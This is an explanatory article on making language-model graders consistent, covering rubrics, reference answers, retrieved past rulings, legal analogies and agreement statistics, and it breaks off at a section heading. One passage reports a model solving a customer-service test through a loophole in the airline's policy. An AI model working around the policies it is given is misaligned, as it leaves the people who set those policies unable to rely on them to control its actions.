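# Making model graders consistent with rubrics, reference answers and past rulings

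## What a model grader is and how it can be held to a standard

A model grader is a language model that scores or judges a piece of work, such as a student's exam script, a support agent's reply to a customer or, most often in the research literature, another language model's answer. Research papers usually call such a grader an "LLM judge". *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of model graders to the shortcomings of human graders and older automatic measures. Human graders are slow and expensive. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they miss qualities such as coherence.

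Inconsistent grading predates language models. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts. The markers had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale that ends at 18. A model grader can also return a different verdict when it is run again on the same script minutes later. Builders of graders use four main devices to reduce inconsistency: rubrics, reference answers, scored examples and retrieved past rulings. Courts have long had to treat like cases alike, and two of their methods, sentencing grids and the duty to follow precedent, are similar enough to these devices to be worth comparing.

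### What goes in and what comes out

Everything reaches the grader as one stretch of text, the prompt. It holds the task (what the writer of the work had to do), the work itself and instructions on how to grade. Li and colleagues describe grading as a function with four inputs and three outputs:

result, explanation, feedback = E(type, criteria, item, references)

A model grader judges an item of work by criteria such as factual accuracy or fluency. It may also compare the item with reference texts. The result can be a number, a label such as pass or fail, or a ranking. Many graders return only the result, without an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

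The "type" is the form of the question. A grader can score one item alone, choose the better of two, or rank a whole list. Results in one form can't be reliably converted into results in another. A grader may give answer A five points and answer B four, then prefer B in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, yet not A to C. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score each answer in pairs of good answers separately, 50 times each. The average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other, but the same models regularly picked winners when told to choose.

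Unlike a human examiner, who remembers the previous script, a model grader normally starts each item afresh, with no access to its earlier results unless someone puts them in the prompt. Each of the four devices works by adding something to the prompt.

### Where people use model graders

The best-known use of model graders is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In Arena-Hard, a grader compares a model's answer to each of 500 prompts with a baseline model's answer, and the verdicts are combined into one score. Graders also filter items one by one, as in content moderation or flagging answers for a safety review. Developers also use graders in training. The model being trained writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model towards answers with higher scores. Alternatively, developers use the grader's choices between pairs of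 answers to train a separate reward model, which then supplies the scores.

These uses tolerate inconsistency to different degrees. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran one grader three times on the same Arena-Hard answers with the same instructions. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. That is tolerable for comparing two models. It is less tolerable for a crowded leaderboard, where the three runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. It is bad for a filter, because each verdict counts separately and the changes can't cancel out.

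### Why the same work gets different scores

Part of the variation comes from sampling. A language model produces text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and the program draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the program should always take the most likely piece. In practice, a hosted model can still give different outputs for the same input at temperature zero. Yagubyan points to the way providers batch requests together and to tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic. Yorke's three runs were all at temperature zero, on a fixed model version, on a single day.

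A small difference early in the text can change the rest of the reasoning. This is probably why graders in Yorke's experiment were much more consistent when they gave a verdict without reasoning first. Rerunning them changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when they reasoned first. But the verdict-only version of the default set-up, which also dropped some other instructions, called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default. The experiment could not show which version's verdicts were better. Reruns also changed close calls far more often than clear ones.

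A grader's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders the same items under pairs of instructions that differed only in phrasing. One pair began "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". After subtracting each grader's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt, they found that rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, most of all when the grader had to give a rating from one to five. The requested output format can matter too. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that one part of the model's computation evaluates the work and a separate, format-specific part turns that evaluation into an answer. If so, the same evaluation could produce different verdicts in different formats.

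Outcomes also vary with the choice of model. When Yorke replaced OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35.0% of outcomes changed. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.3% changed. These figures are rough, because they come from single runs and the software settings differed along with the model, but they are well above the share that changed when GPT-4.1 was rerun.

Repeated runs and a majority vote can average out the sampling noise. They help much less when the instructions leave a question open, because the answer then varies with the model and the phrasing. The four devices mainly address such questions.

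### One refund and four devices

A shop's written policy is to refund any item returned unworn within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes on day 28 to ask how to send back a jacket. The shop's support agent answers on day 33 and grants the refund. A model grader receives the policy, the customer's message and the agent's reply, with an instruction to return "pass" if the reply follows the policy and "fail" if not.

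The policy doesn't cover delays that are the shop's fault. A grader could defend a fail, since the customer cannot return the jacket within 30 days, or a pass, since the customer asked in time. With no other guidance, the grader may give either verdict, with a fluent reason each time.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which the grader scores the work. Here it might give four points for the right decision, counting the 30 days up to the customer's first message, three for stating the reason, two for explaining how to return the jacket and one for courtesy, with a pass at seven. This rubric settles how to treat the shop's delay in every refund, including refunds nobody had in mind when it was written. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes a hypothetical refund agent whose grader uses a rubric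 to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks the rest, such as whether the refund went through and stayed under a limit.

A reference answer is an answer that someone has accepted as correct for one particular question, and the grader compares other answers with it. The support manager might write the ideal reply to this customer: "You contacted us on day 28, so the refund stands. Here is the return label." The grader can then check the agent's reply against the manager's, but the manager must write a new one for the next customer.

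Scored examples are pieces of work with their accepted scores, chosen in advance and included in every prompt. The shop might pick three old replies, such as one excellent, one middling and one that refused a valid refund. These examples indicate how strict the grader should be. Whether they help with the jacket depends on whether one of them happens to involve a delay by the shop.

Past rulings are earlier decisions on similar items, each stored with the item's facts and a label recording the outcome. For every new reply, a search program copies the nearest rulings into the prompt. For the jacket, it might find a ruling labelled "pass" about a pair of boots, where the customer wrote on day 29 and the shop answered on day 31 and granted a refund. A reply about a broken zip would bring up other rulings. A poor search therefore gives the grader a poor standard, and a wrong label will spread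 to every similar case that retrieves it.

### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards fits these choices well. A rule attaches a fixed result to facts that anyone can specify in advance, while a standard states a principle and leaves its application to whoever decides the case. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule and a duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable" as an example of a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and judges giving a standard its content afterwards.

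A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone must think through the situations beforehand, but less work to apply. Korobkin concludes that rules work better where the same dispute comes up often, and standards where disputes are rare or vary a great deal. Rules therefore seem to suit a grader that handles thousands of refund replies a week, at least for the routine ones. But a rule can be overinclusive, catching cases outside its purpose, or underinclusive, missing cases within it. Failing the reply about the jacket because day 33 comes after day 30 would be a fair example of overinclusion.

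Korobkin treats rules and standards as two ends of a spectrum. A speed limit with enough unpredictable exceptions becomes a standard, and precedent can turn a standard into a rule. Suppose the law requires "habitable" apartments and a court finds that one without heating fails the test. If later courts reach the same result by reasoning afresh, the law is still a standard, though a consistently applied one. If they rely on the first decision, they are applying a rule that an apartment without heating is not habitable. Rubrics can also fall anywhere on this spectrum. For example, "counts the days up to the first message" is a rule and "courteous" is a standard. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. Retrieved rulings can turn a vague word in a grading instruction into a rule, as precedent can with "habitable".

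### The legal terms

*Stare decisis* is the doctrine that courts follow earlier decisions in like cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that, in common law, the doctrine holds even when the later court believes the earlier one got the law wrong. Such a ruling is binding, which means the decision must follow from it. A judge may weigh a persuasive ruling and depart from it.

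Distinguishing means declining to apply a past ruling because the new case differs in a way that matters. The later court's narrower ruling must keep the facts that counted in the earlier case, add a new fact and leave the earlier result standing. A grader could distinguish the boots from the case of a customer who wrote on day 29 and then ignored the shop's answer for two months.

Overruling means declaring that a past ruling is wrong and that courts should no longer follow it. Only some courts can do this, and a lower court can never overrule a higher one. Even a court that may overrule its own decisions generally needs a stronger reason than disagreement, such as that the old decision is "plainly" wrong.

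A sentencing grid is a table that turns the seriousness of an offence and the offender's record into a range of sentences. The U.S. federal grid has 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history, for a total of 258 boxes. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), offence level 12 gives 10 to 16 months for someone with little or no record and 30 to 37 months for someone in the highest category. Under the Commission's manual, the judge must still consider other factors listed in the statute after finding the box.

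| Device | What the grader sees | Nearest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The same weighted criteria for every item | Sentencing grid |
| Retrieved past rulings | Stored decisions close to this item | Case law |
| Scored examples | The same few scored items every time | A fixed set of leading cases |
| Reference answer | An accepted answer to this one question | None close |

The reference answer has no close legal counterpart because it applies to only one question. Courts value a precedent for what it implies about the next case, while the manager's ideal reply to the jacket customer doesn't clearly show how to answer anyone else.

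The other pairings are also loose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models with judges at length, but it mainly treats the training data as precedent, and that data shapes a model before it sees any case. A ruling in the prompt is weaker, because a court has a legal duty to follow precedent, whereas a grader has only some text and an instruction to follow it. "Binding" therefore describes what the builder wants, and experiments are needed to find out whether the model complies.

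### What to ask of each device

The first question about any device is how much it improves a grader's consistency and how much it improves its accuracy, since it can improve one without the other. A grader is consistent if it gives similar scores to similar work, whether or not the scores are right. Accuracy is how well the scores agree with an accepted standard, such as expert consensus or a checkable answer. On the measure that Bellibatlu and colleagues use, a grader gets a perfect score even if it is wrong about every item, as long as it is wrong in the same way under both wordings. A rubric with a bad criterion could produce such a grader.

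A fixed standard can also lead a grader to reject a good answer that the standard's writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports an example from τ²-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted this as a failure, although in Anthropic's view the customer ended up better off. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution wrong merely because it departs from the expected one. Nagl reviewed automatic graders for legal answers and found none that anyone had tested on such alternative solutions.

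## Measuring how inconsistent a grader is

A builder who doesn't measure a grader's consistency before adding a rubric or a store of past rulings can't tell whether the addition helped. To measure it, the builder collects several gradings of a fixed set of items, including plenty of borderline ones, and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes between gradings | What a difference in scores suggests |
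|---|---|
| Nothing | Random noise in the grader |
| The wording of the instructions | Verdicts that depend on phrasing |
| The scale, such as 0–5 instead of 0–100 | Numbers with no fixed meaning for the grader |
| The grading model | Instructions that allow more than one reading |
| Several human experts grade instead | A mistaken grader, or experts with no shared standard |

Rerunning the grader on identical input should come first, because the noise this measures is present in all the other comparisons. If 10% of verdicts change on a rerun and 14% change after a rewording, the new wording accounts for only about four of those 14 percentage points. Each grading should also start from a clean prompt, because a visible earlier score can pull the next one towards it.

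### Correcting for chance agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items that get the same verdict twice. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two graders who each apply one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement would be slightly below chance.

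Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated gradings with the same pass rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose the shop has 100 refund replies graded twice. Both gradings pass 70 replies and both fail 14. Another 8 pass only the first time and 8 pass only the second time. The raw agreement is 84%, which sounds respectable. But each grading passes 78 replies and fails 22, so two unrelated gradings would both pass 0.78 × 0.78 = 60.8% of replies and both fail 0.22 × 0.22 = 4.8%. That makes p_e about 0.657, and

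κ = (0.84 − 0.657) / (1 − 0.657) ≈ 0.53

In other words, the grader achieved only about half of the agreement that chance left available.

Researchers also use two measures closely related to kappa. Scott's pi uses one pooled pass rate for both gradings, so in this example it gives the same 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and can count a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement on alpha.

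Correcting for chance agreement makes a practical difference. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen automatic graders mark answers to trivia questions. Some graders agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one. When Scott's pi was above 0.8, the grader's overall scores were within about five points of the human ones.

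Kappa, however, depends on the mix of items. If nearly every reply deserves a pass, a few disagreements can push it very low. A builder should report the raw agreement and the pass rate alongside it, and compare kappas before and after a change only on the same items.

### Repeating the grading

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each, with identical prompts and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source article, alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of these comparisons. Increasing the number of runs to ten did not change these figures significantly,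 so three runs are probably enough to estimate the noise.

A majority vote over the three runs brought the summary verdicts 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points closer to the human labels. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. That drop is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for the trade-off between consistency and accuracy that Haldar and Hockenmaier see in it.

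Some newer models give much more consistent grades when they repeat the task. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three models each graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature zero. Alpha across the repeats was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The prompts included an official answer and a detailed grading regulation, which may explain part of the improvement.

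A test set of clear-cut items will make most graders look reliable, so the choice of items matters at least as much as the choice of model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders. A consistent grader prefers the same answer each time, so the test picks up random noise as well as any preference for whichever answer comes first. The easy pairs used answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard pairs used answers from a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and Llama 3.1 8B on 22.1% and 57.3%.

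People contradicted one another on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Feng and colleagues showed the two orders of each pair to different people, so these figures measure disagreement between people and don't show that Gemini is more consistent than an individual person.

They also tried several prompts on one small model and found that its overall rate of inconsistency barely changed. Rewording may still affect the grader, because individual verdicts can change while the overall rate stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared verdicts item by item and did find an effect, so a builder should also compare them that way.

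### Numerical scores and the choice of scale

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. Essay scores vary because the essays differ in quality, because some graders are harsher than others, and because of noise. The intraclass correlation estimates the fraction of this variation that comes from the essays. It is 1 if all graders give each essay the same score. The "absolute agreement" version treats differences in harshness as disagreement, so it is below 1 if one grader always gives two points less than another, even though the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1.

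There are separate versions for a single grader and for the average of a panel. The panel figure is normally higher because individual graders' quirks partly cancel out, so a report should state which one it gives.

Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on the items being graded. The same two-point gap lowers the correlation more among essays of similar quality than among essays that range from terrible to excellent. The correlation can also fall when a grader uses only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of 12 graders bunched near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to separate good answers from mediocre ones.

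*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test whether the grading scale affects scores. Six models scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. If the scale made no difference, each model's scores would match after conversion to a common scale. They nearly did for toxicity, moral choices and the similarity of two sentences, where the average intraclass correlation across scales was about 0.95. For open-ended chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, reached only 0.48. The models ran at temperature one, so some of the disagreement may come from random variation between runs.

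Twelve graduate students then scored 150 of the items on all three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. This is only a weak reason to try 0–5 first, because the differences are small, each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and the best scale varied. It was 0–10 for chatbot answers and 0–100 for sentence similarity.

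The breakdown by task is more useful than the overall ranking of scales. On the 0–5 scale, the panel of models had a high intraclass correlation over all items (0.944), but the figure varied by task. It was 0.969 for sentence similarity, 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for summaries. The human panel reached 0.899 for chatbot answers and 0.930 for summaries. Averaging twelve people gives a steadier score than averaging six models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a builder who tests a grader on mixed work should report the results for each kind separately.

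### Consistent but wrong

None of these measures can detect a mistake that all the gradings share. Suppose the shop's rubric wrongly counts the 30 days up to the shop's answer instead of the customer's first message, and 12 of the 100 test replies correctly grant a refund after the shop was slow to answer. Three different models could apply the rubric perfectly and have a kappa of 1 with one another, yet each would wrongly fail those 12 replies. Reruns, rewordings and majority votes would all repeat the mistake.

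*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separately measures the consistency and accuracy of a grader that checks solutions to maths problems against a list of rubric items. The grader's verdicts serve as training rewards. When it graded each of 10 fixed solutions 10 times with the same prompt, its repeated verdicts on whether a solution met a rubric item agreed 98.3% of the time. On a larger sample of 664 rubric items from 100 solutions, it agreed with human annotators on only 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76.

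The 98.3% figure is not corrected for chance agreement. The human comparison implies a chance agreement of about 55%, and if the same rate applied to the repeats, their kappa would be about 0.96. Judged against these annotators, who were two of the paper's authors, the grader is much more consistent than accurate, so running it again would remove very little of the error.

Inconsistency does limit accuracy. In the worked example, 16 of the 100 replies passed in one grading and failed in the other. One verdict in each pair must be wrong, so the two gradings together contain at least 16 errors, and their average accuracy can't exceed 92%. It could be far lower, since both gradings may be wrong about some of the 84 replies they agree on.

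### When the experts disagree

Measuring a grader's accuracy requires a standard, which for most written work is the judgment of human experts. This works well when the experts agree. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, human graders had a Scott's pi of about 0.96 with their own majority vote, and the best model grader scored about 0.08 lower. Because the questions had clear answers, the gap was due to the model's errors.

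People agree much less when they judge chatbot conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human graders matched the majority human verdict 82.7% of the time, but their alpha with one another was only 0.478. A grader that copied one of these people perfectly would, on average, reach only about 0.478 with the others. Qwen3's alpha with the human graders was 0.426, which is poor by the usual threshold of 0.8 but close to the humans' alpha with one another.

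Agreement among human graders also varies. For SummEval, a collection of scored summaries, experts had an agreement coefficient of 0.413 in their first round and 0.713 in the second. Between the experts and crowdworkers, alpha was at most 0.247 on any criterion. A figure for agreement with humans therefore means little without knowing who graded and how they prepared. Builders should also ask each expert to regrade some items after a delay, because the benchmarks that Haldar and Hockenmaier used had no data on whether people give the same item the same grade twice.

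The Thai bar-exam study shows how a low figure for human graders can arise. In its first phase, eight language models and 42 students and practitioners answered three essay questions, and examiners marked the answers without knowing that any came from a model. In the second phase, three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays, five per question. They all received the question, the official answer, the Bar Council's grading regulation and the candidate's essay. The examiners did not discuss their standards beforehand.

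Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few essays, and the 95% interval for the examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Part of the models' agreement came from the shared materials, since their alpha fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the official answer.

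On two of the three questions, the examiners and the models were equally consistent, with an alpha of 0.75 each. The whole gap came from the remaining question, mainly from three essays that gave the right conclusion about a company's liability but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the exception that the official answer treats as decisive. One examiner gave these essays 1, 1 and 2 points out of ten, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a correct answer with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with "good" reasoning, but it doesn't cover a missing citation, so either reading is defensible.

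Most of the models graded these three essays much like the two lenient examiners. Of the 26, 22 averaged five points or more, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and it gave one of the essays 5.5. Models that did well in the exam were not stricter. The models' higher alpha therefore shows that most of them fill this gap in the regulation in a similar way, not that they grade better than examiners. Three essays on one question can't establish how general this is.

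A builder who picks the model that agrees best with the examiners' average would choose the lenient reading without noticing, because two of the three examiners held it. The builder would reject a model that shared the strict examiner's view because it would look less accurate. It is safer to look at the items on which experts disagree and decide what the standard should be. Here, the Bar Council could settle the question by amending its regulation to cover missing citations, and any grader that departed from the amended rule would then be wrong.

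## Writing a detailed scoring rubric

To write a scoring rubric, a builder chooses the criteria, words them so that a grader can check them, gives each a weight and decides whether to use the same list for every task. The builder also decides whether to show the grader all the criteria at once or one at a time.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, tests how well models reply in medical conversations. Each conversation has its own criteria, which the grader marks as met or not met. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something the reply should do and negative points if it describes a fault. The 500 conversations used in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) have 2 to 32 criteria each, with an average of 11.5. Nagl reports that on 34 of HealthBench's criteria, known as the consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians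 about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That supports using a model grader for those 34, but the comparison doesn't cover the others.

### Choosing the criteria

A rubric's criteria should be based on what a good answer must contain. Some graders instead split each answer into separate claims and check them one by one, which researchers call atomic grading. In holistic grading, the grader gives one overall verdict. Checking only the claims in an answer can't show what the answer leaves out. For example, every sentence in a reply to a refund request might be correct, but the reply might never explain how to return the item.

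*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four sets of instructions for model graders. Graders received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partially supported. Depending on the instructions, the grader split the candidate into claims, split the reference into claims and checked that the candidate covered each, did both, or gave an overall verdict guided by a few qualities such as correctness and completeness.

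The differences were largest on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. Half of the 400 candidates copied the reference, and the rest gave only the first half of the expected answers.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Overall verdict | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
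| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate answer and 87% when it split the reference answer. Splitting the reference answer used 28% to 29% more text than giving an overall verdict.

The test favoured splitting the reference, because the incomplete answers lacked the kind of item that a split reference lists. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, splitting the candidate did at least as well as an overall verdict. Zhang also relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that the original labels treated as incomplete. One of them gave the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out its earlier passage. Under the new labels, splitting the candidate scored best by a narrow margin and splitting the reference scored worst. These differences depend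 on a few answers and one person's opinion, but a builder still needs to decide early whether an omission counts as a fault. If it does, the rubric has to list what a complete answer contains.

When more than one conclusion is defensible, Nagl recommends giving points for the reasoning rather than for the result alone. If the criterion is "concludes that the company is liable", a lucky guess earns points and a well-argued answer that reaches the opposite conclusion doesn't. An answer can meet the criterion "identifies the exception and applies it to the facts" whichever conclusion it reaches.

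### Making each criterion checkable

A criterion is checkable if two people with the same materials would normally reach the same verdict. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* when they built RuVerBench, a benchmark for graders that check one criterion at a time. From human-written criteria for research reports and coding agents' work logs, they removed any that depended on taste, relied on missing information, combined several independent conditions or couldn't be settled from the available evidence. For example, nobody can check whether a report has the "most up-to-date" information unless the criterion specifies a date or a source. About 6% of the criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable.

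Most such criteria are easy to fix. "Uses recent figures" could become "uses figures from 2025 or later", and "is polite and accurate" could become two criteria. Yes-or-no criteria tend to produce better agreement than criteria with partial credit, but Nagl warns that this is partly because coarse labels discard information, and that splitting criteria into smaller pieces doesn't always help. A grader should also be able to answer "not applicable" or "uncertain", since neither means the same as "not met".

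A rubric needs to explain when a negative criterion is met. The HealthBench grading prompt in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* defines a criterion such as "is overly verbose" as met only if the reply has that fault. Without this instruction, a grader could easily mark the criterion as met for a concise reply because the reply did well. The prompt also specifies that a reply doesn't need to include every example listed after "such as" to meet a criterion.

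RuVerBench gives a good idea of how reliably models check criteria that have passed this kind of filter. It has 2,458 items, each with a report or log, one criterion and a human verdict. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81) and then resolved their disagreements. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models and reported balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so random guessing scores 50%.

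Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best model on the research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on the coding logs, with 89.4%. People averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs, but their scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from their own verdicts. Scores also varied by type of criterion. On the reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% for format and 86.4% for logic.

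Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If a grader judged each criterion correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every verdict right on a ten-item rubric only about 35% of the time.

The models typically erred by accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. A criterion can be worded to guard against both by stating how much is enough ("names at least two side effects") and what is optional. A general instruction to be strict is riskier. On a sample of the coding logs, it improved Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but made Kimi K2.6 worse by 9.2 points.

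Repeating the check and taking a majority vote improved accuracy, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. A vote among different models might also correct mistakes that one model makes every time, because the errors of the three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on logs.

### Setting the weights

Weights fix in advance how much each criterion counts, much as a sentencing grid does for the seriousness of an offence. The usual formula for combining them is:

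score = points earned, including penalties / sum of all positive points

Suppose the shop writes a new rubric for refund replies. It gives 5 points for the right decision, 3 for explaining how to return the item and 2 for saying when the money will arrive. It subtracts 4 points if the reply promises something the shop doesn't offer. The maximum is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, because penalties don't count towards it.

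An agent makes the right decision and explains how to return the jacket, but doesn't say when the money will arrive and promises a free courier that doesn't exist. It should score (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4, but if the grader misses the false promise, it scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.7, that one wrong verdict turns a fail into a pass. A mistake on the 2-point criterion would have moved the score by only 0.2. A builder should check a grader's accuracy on the most heavily weighted criteria separately, because good average accuracy can hide errors there.

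Scores can also be negative. A reply that met only the 2-point criterion and made a false promise would get −0.2, so the builder has to decide whether to set negative scores to zero.

Without penalties, an answer with a serious error can still score well by earning points for everything else. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model grader marked three model-written judgments from an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. The grader had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric can list such errors in advance and attach a large penalty or an automatic fail, although the study didn't test whether this would have corrected the grader's scores.

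Criteria that don't always apply are also hard to score. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but one defensible answer to A means that B never arises. A perfect answer of this kind gets 4/10 if B still counts towards the maximum, and 4/4 if it doesn't, which is full marks for less work. Neither result is obviously fair, and Nagl leaves the rule to the examiner. Whatever the rule, ordinary code should add up the points, because models sometimes get the sum wrong.

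### One rubric for every task or one for each question

A general rubric might list criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. It takes little work because the builder writes it only once, but the grader has to work out what an accurate and complete answer to each question would contain. A question-specific rubric states what that answer should contain.

In legal grading, the evidence mostly favours question-specific rubrics. Nagl reports a study in which GPT-5 graded German law exams. Its agreement with human graders was measured by a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily. Without a grading scheme or sample solution, agreement was 0.31 for criminal law and 0.58 for public law. With both, it rose to 0.60 and 0.91, and the scheme helped more than the solution. However, the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders, and the public-law exam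 had only 16 scripts. In another German study, human graders were also more consistent with a scheme, with a spread of 2.94 points between them compared with 5.25 without one.

General criteria can work if something else in the prompt shows what a correct answer should contain. In BenGER, a set of German legal case solutions, a grader given ten general criteria and a reference solution produced scores that had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. General criteria would probably work for the shop too, since one refund policy covers thousands of replies and the grader can read it each time. An exam with new facts every year has no such shared text.

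The main drawback of question-specific rubrics is the work they take. Each item in PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, took experts about three hours to build, including the rubric.

### Having a model write the rubric

Models can draft rubrics in seconds, and *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tests how good these rubrics are. In its test, GER-Eval, models write their own criteria and then apply them. Five models from 2024 wrote rubrics for chatbot answers, open-ended dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. People had already scored all four kinds of text with their own criteria.

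The models usually produced five to seven criteria. When GPT-4o wrote a rubric for chatbot answers without examples, 83% of its distinct criteria matched one that people had used. For GPT-4o-mini's rubric for news summaries, the figure was 40%. This measure doesn't count human criteria that the model left out, so even 100% would not show that a rubric is complete.

Siro and colleagues then had different models apply the same model-written rubric. For dialogue, the intraclass correlation between the models ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on the criteria Llama 3.3 wrote and from 0.40 to 0.78 on those GPT-4o wrote. For biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion, whichever model wrote the rubric.

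Human-written criteria didn't solve this problem. With them, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue, but only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. The problem therefore probably lay in both the rubrics and the graders' poor grasp of the subject. Newer models may do better.

A model that drafts a rubric from a reference solution has to invent things the solution doesn't contain, such as how many points each step deserves and which alternatives are equally good. Nagl suggests having the model mark where each criterion came from, so the examiner can see which ones are guesses. The examiner should then review and adopt the draft before grading starts.

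### Grading criteria together or one at a time

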